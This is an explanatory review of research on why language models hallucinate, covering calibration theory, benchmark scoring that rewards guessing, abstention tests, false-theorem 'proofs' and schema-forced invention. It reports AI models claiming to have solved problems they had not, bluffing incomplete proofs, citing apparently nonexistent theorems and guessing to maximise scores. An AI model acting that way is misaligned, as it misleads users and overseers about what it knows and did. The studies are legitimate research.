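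This requirement is modest, because a model that gives every plausible text the same probability also has a δ of zero. Anyone with samples of training text and model output could estimate δ directly, but the main evidence Kalai and colleagues cite concerns other kinds of calibration. For example, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on such questions differs from calibration over the statements a model writes.

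The bound also needs many wrong answers for each right one. For a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is at least 1, and since a model that merely guesses has an err_iiv of 0.5, the right-hand side can't rise above zero. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain:

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

Here C is the smallest number of choices and opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach. Kalai and colleagues apply the bound to trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. In their example, such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each. That makes opt one half and C 2, so the model must be wrong at least half the time.

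Birthdays suit the theory unusually well because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Many other facts are easier to guess. A name often suggests a nationality, for example, and a model that uses such clues can guess more accurately than the theorem allows for arbitrary facts.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship by controlling how often facts were repeated. They used a public database to create facts about films, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They then trained simple models that predict each item from the one before. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%.

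That is only half of what is implied by the slogan "at least the share of facts seen once". It doesn't violate the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But it means the share of once-seen facts alone doesn't predict the error rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with model type, capacity and data, and they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide. Kalai and colleagues cite the experiments as largely corroborating the theory.

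Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models less well calibrated. While fine-tuning language models on short biographies, they repeated a small part of the training examples, as little as 5%, which concentrated probability on facts the models had learned well. Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, and this result suggests that removing all of them leads to more hallucination than keeping some.

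Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, as other researchers have concluded it is. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what it covers and write "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem, such a program must be badly calibrated as a model of text. They also cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to cover the full range of valid text. Avoiding all errors may therefore require a model to leave out much valid text.

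### Does it matter that the model predicts one word at a time?

This argument does not depend on training the model one token at a time. By the chain rule, training on each next token and training on whole documents have the same statistical goal. Kalai and Vempala therefore reject the suggestion that token-by-token training is a statistical cause of hallucination, though they allow that it might cause hallucination through the computational limits of transformers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) state that their analysis does not rely on next-word prediction, and they compare a model's word-by-word generation to people speaking one word at a time.

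The *Nature* version is easier to misread because it attributes hallucination to "next-word pretraining". Its methods section defines next-word prediction as just the chain-rule factorisation, which applies to any distribution over text. In the theorem, the cause is fitting a model to the distribution of text from a limited sample. This leaves open whether the training objective is to blame.

### Why guessing survives post-training

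Post-training has reduced hallucination considerably, and it can do so at the expense of calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how the field scores models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while an abstention has none, so the best strategy is always to answer, however uncertain the model is.

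"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors may earn 5 or 6, so a model that admits uncertainty can score lower than one that gives a wrong answer.

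Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from unanswered questions. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. Its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were told that errors carried no penalty and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

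This makes it plausible that test scores sustain guessing, but it isn't direct proof. OpenAI says that evaluations do not themselves cause hallucinations but act through the incentives they give developers. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy scores put a cautious model at a disadvantage, but they do not test whether developers change their models when a leaderboard changes its scoring. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning, where a reward of zero for both errors and abstentions would favour guessing for the same reason.

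### Stating the penalty in the question

An old remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school and university entrance exams do. If a wrong answer costs L points, a correct one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, then a model that is right with probability q expects to earn

q − (1 − q)L

by answering. This is positive only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer when an error costs 3 points, for an expected gain of 0.2, but abstain when it costs 9, because it would expect to lose a whole point.

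Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, an approach they call an open rubric. The right penalty varies, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. If the prompt leaves the penalty out, it doesn't specify how cautious the model should be, and no single level of caution is best for every user. They also want to add open rubrics to existing tests, because separate tests for hallucination have attracted little attention.

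In February 2026, they tried this on SimpleQA with four models at default settings. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives the results for prompts with no information about scoring. The rates of wrong and missing answers were calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

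| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the check raised every model's score.

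Stating that penalty in the prompt also helped, even without the check. When the prompt explained the scoring, Grok 4's score under a 1-point penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. These models could adjust their caution somewhat, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the check and would have done better by never answering.

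Kalai and colleagues report that the check also helped when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, but they changed the procedure for that case. When the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. The small gains, of one or two points, therefore show that a second attempt is useful, but they are not evidence that accuracy scoring had stopped penalising abstention.

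Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also have a practical weakness. People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how harmful a wrong answer would be to them. A model could learn to be careful when the prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing the rest of the time.

### Scores that subtract errors

Some evaluators already penalise errors without stating the penalty in the prompt. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall across many fields that also measures whether models abstain when they should. Scores run from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, found that the leading models scored only slightly above 0. Anthropic's models did well because they hallucinated less, and OpenAI's and xAI's mainly because they recalled more facts.

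The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, not among all its answers. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which means it answered about 40% of all questions wrong and abstained on about 6%. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the model's published score of 13, which was the highest at the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10, Grok 4 scored 1, and only five of the models tested scored above zero.

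These results and the SimpleQA figures come from models released in 2025, and their successors may abstain more or less often. Scoring that penalizes errors has since spread. Artificial Analysis counts AA-Omniscience toward version 4.2 of its general Intelligence Index, so a wrong answer can lower a model's overall rank more than an abstention would. According to Kalai's lecture, Anthropic also used a score in 2026 that subtracts a point for each error. With that penalty, a model still gains by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure, which may be far too low a standard for a medical question.

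## When information is missing, do models fill the gap?

Some tasks can't be completed as posed because the prompt leaves out something the answer depends on, unlike a birthday question, which has a true answer even if the model never learned it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for the weight, but a model may assume one and calculate a dose.

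One hypothesis is that models learn to fill gaps from the structure of ordinary documents. Textbooks usually solve the examples they introduce, help pages usually answer the questions in their headings, and people who can't answer a question seldom publish a page about it. After a question, a model trained on such documents would assign more probability to a finished answer than to a remark that information is missing, even when the prompt doesn't support any answer.

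This is still a hypothesis. A direct test would measure how often training documents raise questions without answering them, change that proportion, and train a new model on the altered text. Comparing a base model with its tuned versions gives weaker evidence, but it can show whether the tendency to fill gaps existed before post-training. Experiments that change only the instructions or the answer format can show whether a model is able to leave a gap unfilled, but not where its default behaviour came from.

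### Material that covers part of the question

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models reference material that covered some parts of a question but not others. In one of his five scenarios, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is high enough. The material might cover only the degree, the degree and the average, or all three. Each scenario had six such combinations, making 30 cases with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

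The material for a scenario about UK visas included the facts that applicants pay a health surcharge and that dependants have the same entitlement to public healthcare as the main visa holder, but it left out what the surcharge pays for. A model could easily conclude, wrongly, that healthcare would be free for the whole family.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every case five times. The default prompt described the model as an advisory assistant and supplied the material, but included no rule about using other knowledge. Mohammadi then repeated the test with an added instruction to answer only from the material and point out anything it didn't cover.

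| | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The default rates in the first row are 140 of 196 parts for Haiku and 161 of 178 for Llama, excluding parts the models refused to discuss on safety or policy grounds. With the instruction, both models usually answered the parts the material covered and left the others open. An inability to hold back therefore doesn't explain their default behaviour, although Llama also withheld 7% of the answers it could have given.

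The default rates aren't error rates either, because Mohammadi counted a claim as unsupported even if it was true. A student who asks an adviser three questions may well want the adviser's general knowledge on the third, and the default prompt left the model to decide whether to provide it. The experiment also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, because the instruction changed only the prompt. A pure text predictor might respond to the instruction similarly, since a document that begins with such a rule is more likely to contain statements that information is missing.

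Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers. When Mohammadi replaced it with a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the default rates rose to 85% and 93%, and the rates with the instruction rose to 2% and 9%. The rates were still much lower with the instruction, but the test used only 30 cases, all written by one person.

Most of the remaining problems were answers that were more definite than the material. For example, the material gave 6.5 as the score most programmes require, and a model answered that the score needed is 6.5. Even with the instruction, the stricter judge found some kind of unsupported addition in 17% of Haiku's covered answers and 19% of Llama's. Mohammadi often labelled such cases differently from both judges, so these figures are much less certain than those for uncovered parts.

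### Questions with a missing fact

AbstentionBench tests the same ability on a much larger scale. Its 20 datasets include questions that a model should answer and over 35,000 that it shouldn't answer definitively. Some of these have no known answer, some assume something false, and some lack a necessary detail. To create maths problems of the last kind, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary word problems and deleted everything before the final question. A problem about a farm with 12 hens might be reduced to "How many eggs does the farm collect each week?" (an invented example).

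The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Abstaining can mean admitting ignorance, asking for the missing detail or answering only the part that the information supports. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, with the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 abstaining about equally well when averaged over the datasets.

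A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without causing many unnecessary abstentions. This agrees with Mohammadi's result, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as a basic weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Their automatic judge agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

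### Being asked to prove something false

A request can also contain a false assumption. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) had a language model turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false theorems. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then checked and refined the theorems. For example, a problem about proving that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root became one about proving that it has none. The final set contains 504 problems.

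GPT-5 gave a "proof" of the false statement 29% of the time, the lowest rate among ten models. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about the same number of the original problems, but DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" the false statement 70% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%. Skill at mathematics therefore doesn't fully explain the differences between models.

Difficulty does explain some of the failures. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't. A model that can't work out whether a statement is true has little besides the wording of the request to rely on, and textbook and competition problems that begin "Show that" almost always state something true. The Bayesian argument about likely answers would predict this pattern, but Petrov and colleagues didn't measure how often such statements are false in training text.

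The researchers attribute the behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to accept a user's mistaken claims. To see what happens when the claim doesn't come from the user, they edited a conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself, then asked it for a proof. The rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points, so deference to the user's opinion can't be the whole explanation, although the user was still asking for a proof.

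Telling the models to check the statement first helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34 points to about 36%. Most of the improvement across models came from answers that proved the original, true theorem without mentioning that the user's version was false. These answers are mathematically better, but they still leave the user unaware of the error, much as when a model silently corrects "otters" to "others". Fine-tuning was less effective. After training on examples that mostly showed how to reject a false statement, a small Qwen model still "proved" 51% of the false theorems, down from 55.6%.

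Newer models have improved unevenly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluation platform, includes BrokenArXiv, a test with 87 false statements adapted from the abstracts of recent research papers. A model succeeds if it recognises that a statement is false or admits that it can't prove it. The table compares success on this test with scores on genuine proof problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

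| Model | False research statements not "proved" | Score on USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but claimed to prove most of the false research statements. Some of this gap arises because research statements are harder to check than olympiad problems. But GPT-5.5 did 34 points better than GPT-5.4 on the false statements and only 3 points better on the olympiad. If both models began with ordinary next-token pretraining, as is likely, that objective alone doesn't determine how often a model accepts a false premise.

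### Proofs that only look complete

Even when a statement is true, a model that fails to find a proof may write something that looks like one. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems from the 2025 USAMO. Each model tried every problem four times, and experts with olympiad experience graded the solutions. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven averaged 2 or less.

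The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have. Petrov and colleagues note only two exceptions, both attempts in which OpenAI's o3 conceded that it couldn't give a rigorous solution. Logical errors were the most common fault, and some models, notably o3-mini, dismissed essential steps as "trivial".

The prompt may have encouraged this. It required a thorough answer with every step of the proof and included a warning that skipping steps would lower the grade, but no invitation to stop at a partial result. The models may also have failed to detect their errors, in which case they could hardly have reported them. When o3-mini graded the solutions, even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, it gave its own attempts an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders gave them 0.9.

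Two other faults seem to come from post-training. Developers often train models to put their final answer in a box so that a program can check it, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem required only a proof. The correct answer to one problem was all even numbers. The model QwQ found this answer, but later in its reasoning it settled on a single whole number and boxed 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that don't appear to exist, especially on problems it couldn't solve. Petrov and colleagues suspect that it was trained with internet access and invented sources when it couldn't search for them, but they didn't test this.

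Models have since become much better at these problems. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO, or about 41 out of 42 points. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that the 340 human competitors had a median score of 6 and a top score of 35. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), written by the developers of the software it describes, reports that Claude Fable 5 solved every problem on the 2026 IMO under grading that gave no credit for a proof missing an essential step. None of the 18 runs with less capable models solved Problem 3.

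A higher score doesn't show that a model will report its remaining failures. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially entered the 2026 IMO and earned 30 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The system submitted proofs for all six problems after its own automatic checks had accepted them. Official graders gave the proofs for Problems 3 and 6 only one point each, although both the system's verifier and a separate panel of models had credited them. Submitting doubtful proofs was a reasonable strategy because contestants lose nothing by it, but the automatic checks had mistaken these failed proofs for good ones.

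### A required field with nothing to put in it

In prose, a model can always write that something is unknown. Many business programs instead request JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields and specifies whether each accepts free text or only values from a fixed list, called an enum.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what models do when the source has no value for a required field. In one set of tests, each source is a customer-support ticket that lists details such as its priority and the number of previous contacts. The customer had phoned, but the ticket's only record of the call is a note that nobody transcribed it. The model must fill in three fields. The entries below illustrate the two kinds of schema, and the last column gives GPT-5.5's results on 20 tickets when the schema did not allow blanks.

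| Field | Entry if a blank is allowed | Entry if no blank is allowed | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment (enum) | insufficient_evidence | frustrated | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints (list of texts) | null | a guess, or a note that none are available | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote (text) | null | no quote available | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 invented nothing when the schema allowed blanks or when it answered in prose. When the schema didn't allow blanks, it could still write a disclaimer in the text fields but not in the sentiment field, where it guessed "frustrated". That guess was plausible for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts, but in a database it would look exactly like a value taken from a real conversation. When the tickets did include a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models in the test filled in every field correctly.

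Some software enforces the schema while the model is writing. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, says that the output will follow the schema and won't omit a required field. Software can do this by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescaling the rest. Suppose a model gives "insufficient_evidence" a probability of 90%, "frustrated" 6%, "neutral" 3% and "satisfied" 1%. If the schema omits "insufficient_evidence", the other three become 60%, 30% and 10%. Greedy decoding would then write "frustrated" every time, although the model gave it only a 6% chance before the rescaling.

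In Usman's main experiment, however, the schema was only part of the prompt, so a model could still deviate from it. Each model received 40 social-media posts with their like and reply counts but not the replies themselves, and was asked to describe how people had reacted. The table gives the share of answers that described a reaction that couldn't be determined from the prompt.

| Model | Prose | JSON, blank allowed | JSON, no blank allowed |
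|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

For GPT-5.5, the format is clearly the cause, because it handled the same posts almost perfectly in prose. It never broke the format, though it could have, as Haiku did every time and Opus did in 39 of 53 trials. For Llama and Sonnet, the format can't be the main cause, since both invented reactions in at least 95% of their prose answers. Usman stresses that ten of the 13 models reached 100% when no blank was allowed, but most of those were already close to that rate without a schema.

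An instruction not to infer sentiment also became less reliable when fields were required. It had lowered the rate of invented reactions from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the prose task, but with required fields it made no difference to four of six models, with only ten trials for each. A developer who tests such an instruction in prose and then switches to JSON could lose its benefit without noticing.

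Allowing models to leave a field blank isn't always enough either. Usman ran five small open models with software that enforced the schema but permitted "insufficient_evidence" or a null in every field. In 200 trials, the models never left the sentiment, themes or sample reaction blank. They left the level of controversy blank 12 times. Usman interprets this as a refusal to use the blank where it would mean giving up an answer. But "positive" and "negative" may also be much more common than blanks as values for a sentiment field in training text, and the results fit either explanation.

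Usman used artificial posts and tickets, so the rates may differ on real documents. But real instructions sometimes require models to fill in missing information. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, requires models to fill certain fields even when the image doesn't contain the information. If the schema has no default, models must put hash characters in a text field and the first listed value in an enum. A reader can recognise the hash characters as a placeholder but can't tell the enum value from a real answer.

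A better schema includes a value for missing information. The extraction prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), a study of hospital discharge notes, has models answer "yes", "no" or "not_documented". The value for active substance use is "no" if the patient denies drinking and "not_documented" if the note never mentions the subject. The prompt explicitly warns against using "no" when the note doesn't mention something, because a doctor might then mistake missing information for a negative finding.

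Scoring can also support this. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark of business documents, gives credit for a null when the source has no value and counts an invented value as an error. An unrelated benchmark of the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), counts invented values separately from missed ones because invented values put false information into a database, while missed values only leave true information out.

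### Base models and tuned models

Testing a model at successive stages of training can show when it acquires its default behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. The stages were, in order, instruction tuning, training on preferences between pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check. The researchers compared each version with the Llama 3.1 8B base model it was built on.

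In most situations, the first two stages made the models abstain more often when they should. This is evidence against the idea that tuning a model to be helpful always makes it fill gaps. But when the question lacked necessary context, post-training made abstention worse, and it dropped sharply during instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning then lowered abstention overall. Results were consistent with 70-billion-parameter models.

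Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuning data contained few prompts with missing context. If so, the model mostly saw complete questions followed by complete answers. Instruction tuning also trains a model to predict the next token, so a version of the original hypothesis may still be right. The model may learn to finish every answer more from the tuning examples than from the web pages and books in pretraining.

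However, the comparison doesn't rule out pretraining as a cause. A drop from the base model's level shows that tuning added to the problem, but the base model may already have filled many gaps. Base models are also harder to score because they sometimes ramble instead of answering, which a judge could mistake for abstention. None of these studies changed the pretraining documents, so the effect of those documents remains untested.

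The differences between the Claude models in Usman's experiment also suggest that post-training matters, though less directly. Usman argues that developers must train models to resist a schema that forces them to invent something, since neither size nor release date explains which models resist. That is plausible, but the models may differ in many other ways. Sonnet's behaviour also depended on the subject. When it couldn't leave a blank, it described imaginary crowds in 90% of trials, yet it refused to invent a customer's complaint in all 20 trials.

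Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, where the reasoning models were otherwise more accurate. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to express it in their answers. These models, at least, sometimes fill the gap after producing signs that information is missing.

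## Does training on one token at a time prevent planning ahead?

A language model writes from left to right and can't delete a token it has written. People usually need some idea of how a proof or a story will end before they write it, so critics have long suspected that a system trained on one token at a time must plan badly. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this criticism combines two claims. One is that small errors accumulate as a model generates text, even if it predicts each token well. The other is that teacher forcing, which trains every prediction on the true preceding tokens, can produce a bad predictor. The distinction matters because a program that checks the output and asks for another attempt can repair occasional errors but can't produce a plan that the model never learned.

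### Errors that accumulate

The best-known version of the accumulation argument comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If every token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability

(1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 500-token text has only a 0.7% chance of containing no errors. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% raises that chance to 61%, but it still falls toward zero as the text gets longer.

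The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version also assumes that only one text is right. That is true of a deciphered message, and the earlier estimates of GPT-4's error rate per token used the same formula. It isn't true of an essay, where many different next words would be acceptable.

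The outcome is very different if the language model can repair errors. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, in which a text that has gone off track has some chance of returning. Suppose a text that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and one that is off track has a 20% chance of recovering (both figures are invented). After 500 steps, the chance of being on track is about 95%, and it stays there however long the text becomes. This way of counting success makes sense when a proof checker rejects bad steps and the language model can try again, or when the language model can correct a mistake later in the text. Miranda proposes comparing the two formulas on real systems but reports no results.

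The original formula can also support optimism, because a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% this rises to 693 steps.

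### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the user named one word, and the model looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

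The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop wasn't just due to earlier errors carrying over into later totals.

Accuracy might fall during a long conversation because the added length is harder to process, or because the model's own mistakes lead to new ones. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so length had some effect. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect with that history. Adding errors lowered the accuracy of all these models, including the largest.

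Errors are therefore not independent, and for these models the accumulation argument is too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token training itself is the cause. A transcript full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum than a transcript with none, so a good text predictor should assign a higher probability to one. Models learn from worked examples in a prompt in much the same way. If this explanation is right, the model is again giving the probable continuation instead of the correct one, but here its own earlier errors made the new error probable.

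Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the pattern. They may also have avoided the problem by ignoring their earlier answers, since their written reasoning did not refer to them. Asking ordinary models to check their work did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the context helped.

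Reasoning models also completed long calculations in a single reply. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432. If errors were independent and GPT-5 never corrected one, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 additions. These results are strong evidence against the idea that long outputs must fail, at least for simple, repetitive work. The researchers also found that errors led to more errors in more realistic agent tasks, but they describe this as a property of current models that further training might change.

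### A path with only one real choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task to test the other claim, that teacher forcing can teach the wrong predictor. The model has to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead outward from one central node. For example, two paths might start at node 7:

- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 → 1
- 7 → 5 → 2 → 8 → 6

The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then gives the start, 7, and the goal, 6. The right answer is 7, 5, 2, 8, 6. The only decision is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 5, because each node after that has only one onward connection.

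Working backward makes the decision easy. Only 8 leads to 6, only 2 leads to 8, and only 5 leads to 2, so the path must begin with 5. But the model has to write 5 first, so it must trace the path internally before it writes anything.

Under teacher forcing, the model can learn to predict most of the answer without such work. When it learns to predict 2, it can see the true previous node, 5, and only has to find the connection that begins with 5. It can predict 8 from 2 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its trainer.

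Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to trace paths. Only predicting the first node after the start still requires that skill, and a single token provides very little training signal. Suppose the model has to combine four operations, with ten candidates for each. There are 10,000 possible combinations, and one with only three correct operations predicts the first node no better than chance, so training doesn't favor partly correct combinations over entirely wrong ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that under certain assumptions the search time grows exponentially with the number of operations.

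### What the models learned

They trained three models on 200,000 examples of each kind of graph: GPT-Mini, a small transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, a transformer pretrained on text; and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The node labels and the order of the connections varied, but the test graphs always had the same shape as the training graphs. The table gives the percentage of complete paths that were correct. The last two columns show the effect of changing how GPT-2 Large was trained.

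| Graph | Guessing | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-2 Large, no true prefix | GPT-2 Large, path written backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
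| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, no model did meaningfully better than it would have by guessing the first step. The models were trained on 200,000 examples of exactly this task, so rarity can't explain the failure. Mamba failed in the same way, so a weakness specific to transformers is also an unlikely explanation.

Further tests support the proposed mechanism. When the researchers gave the models a random first step, the models followed that path to its end at least 95% of the time, except on the graphs with 20 paths. When they gave GPT-Mini the correct first step, it almost always completed the path, even when the path was 40 nodes long. So the model went wrong at the first step, not through errors that accumulated along the way. The wrong answers still looked complete because each was a real, unbroken path that ended at the wrong place.

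Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, to test whether the shortcut had drawn the model away from a step it could otherwise have learned. The model still did no better than chance, so the step is hard to learn on its own. The shortcut does harm because it stops the rest of the path from helping the model learn the first step.

Writing the path backward solved the task because each step then required only a simple lookup. Training without the true prefix gave mixed results. In this method, a meaningless token replaces each earlier token of the answer, so the model must work out the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large learned four of the six kinds of graph tested this way, but GPT-Mini learned only the simplest and Mamba learned none. The models often couldn't fit even the training examples. Where GPT-2 Large succeeded, it learned the later nodes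 first, which suggests that it had learned to work backward. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method worked inconsistently, but treats the successes as evidence that teacher forcing is the problem.

Planning ahead makes a model a better next-token predictor, so log loss favours it over the shortcut. In a graph with two paths, a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69 nats on the first step, while a model that traces the path has none. However, training doesn't produce the model that plans. A model that gives each of the two candidates a probability of 50% is also well calibrated about a choice it can't work out.

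Bachmann and Nagarajan found a milder version of the effect in three-digit addition, where training without the true prefix needed fewer examples than ordinary training. They also speculate that a model trained on novels might learn to explain a twist from the pages before it without learning to set one up. They didn't test this, and they say they don't know whether the failure affects very large models or ordinary text.

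### Making the path learnable

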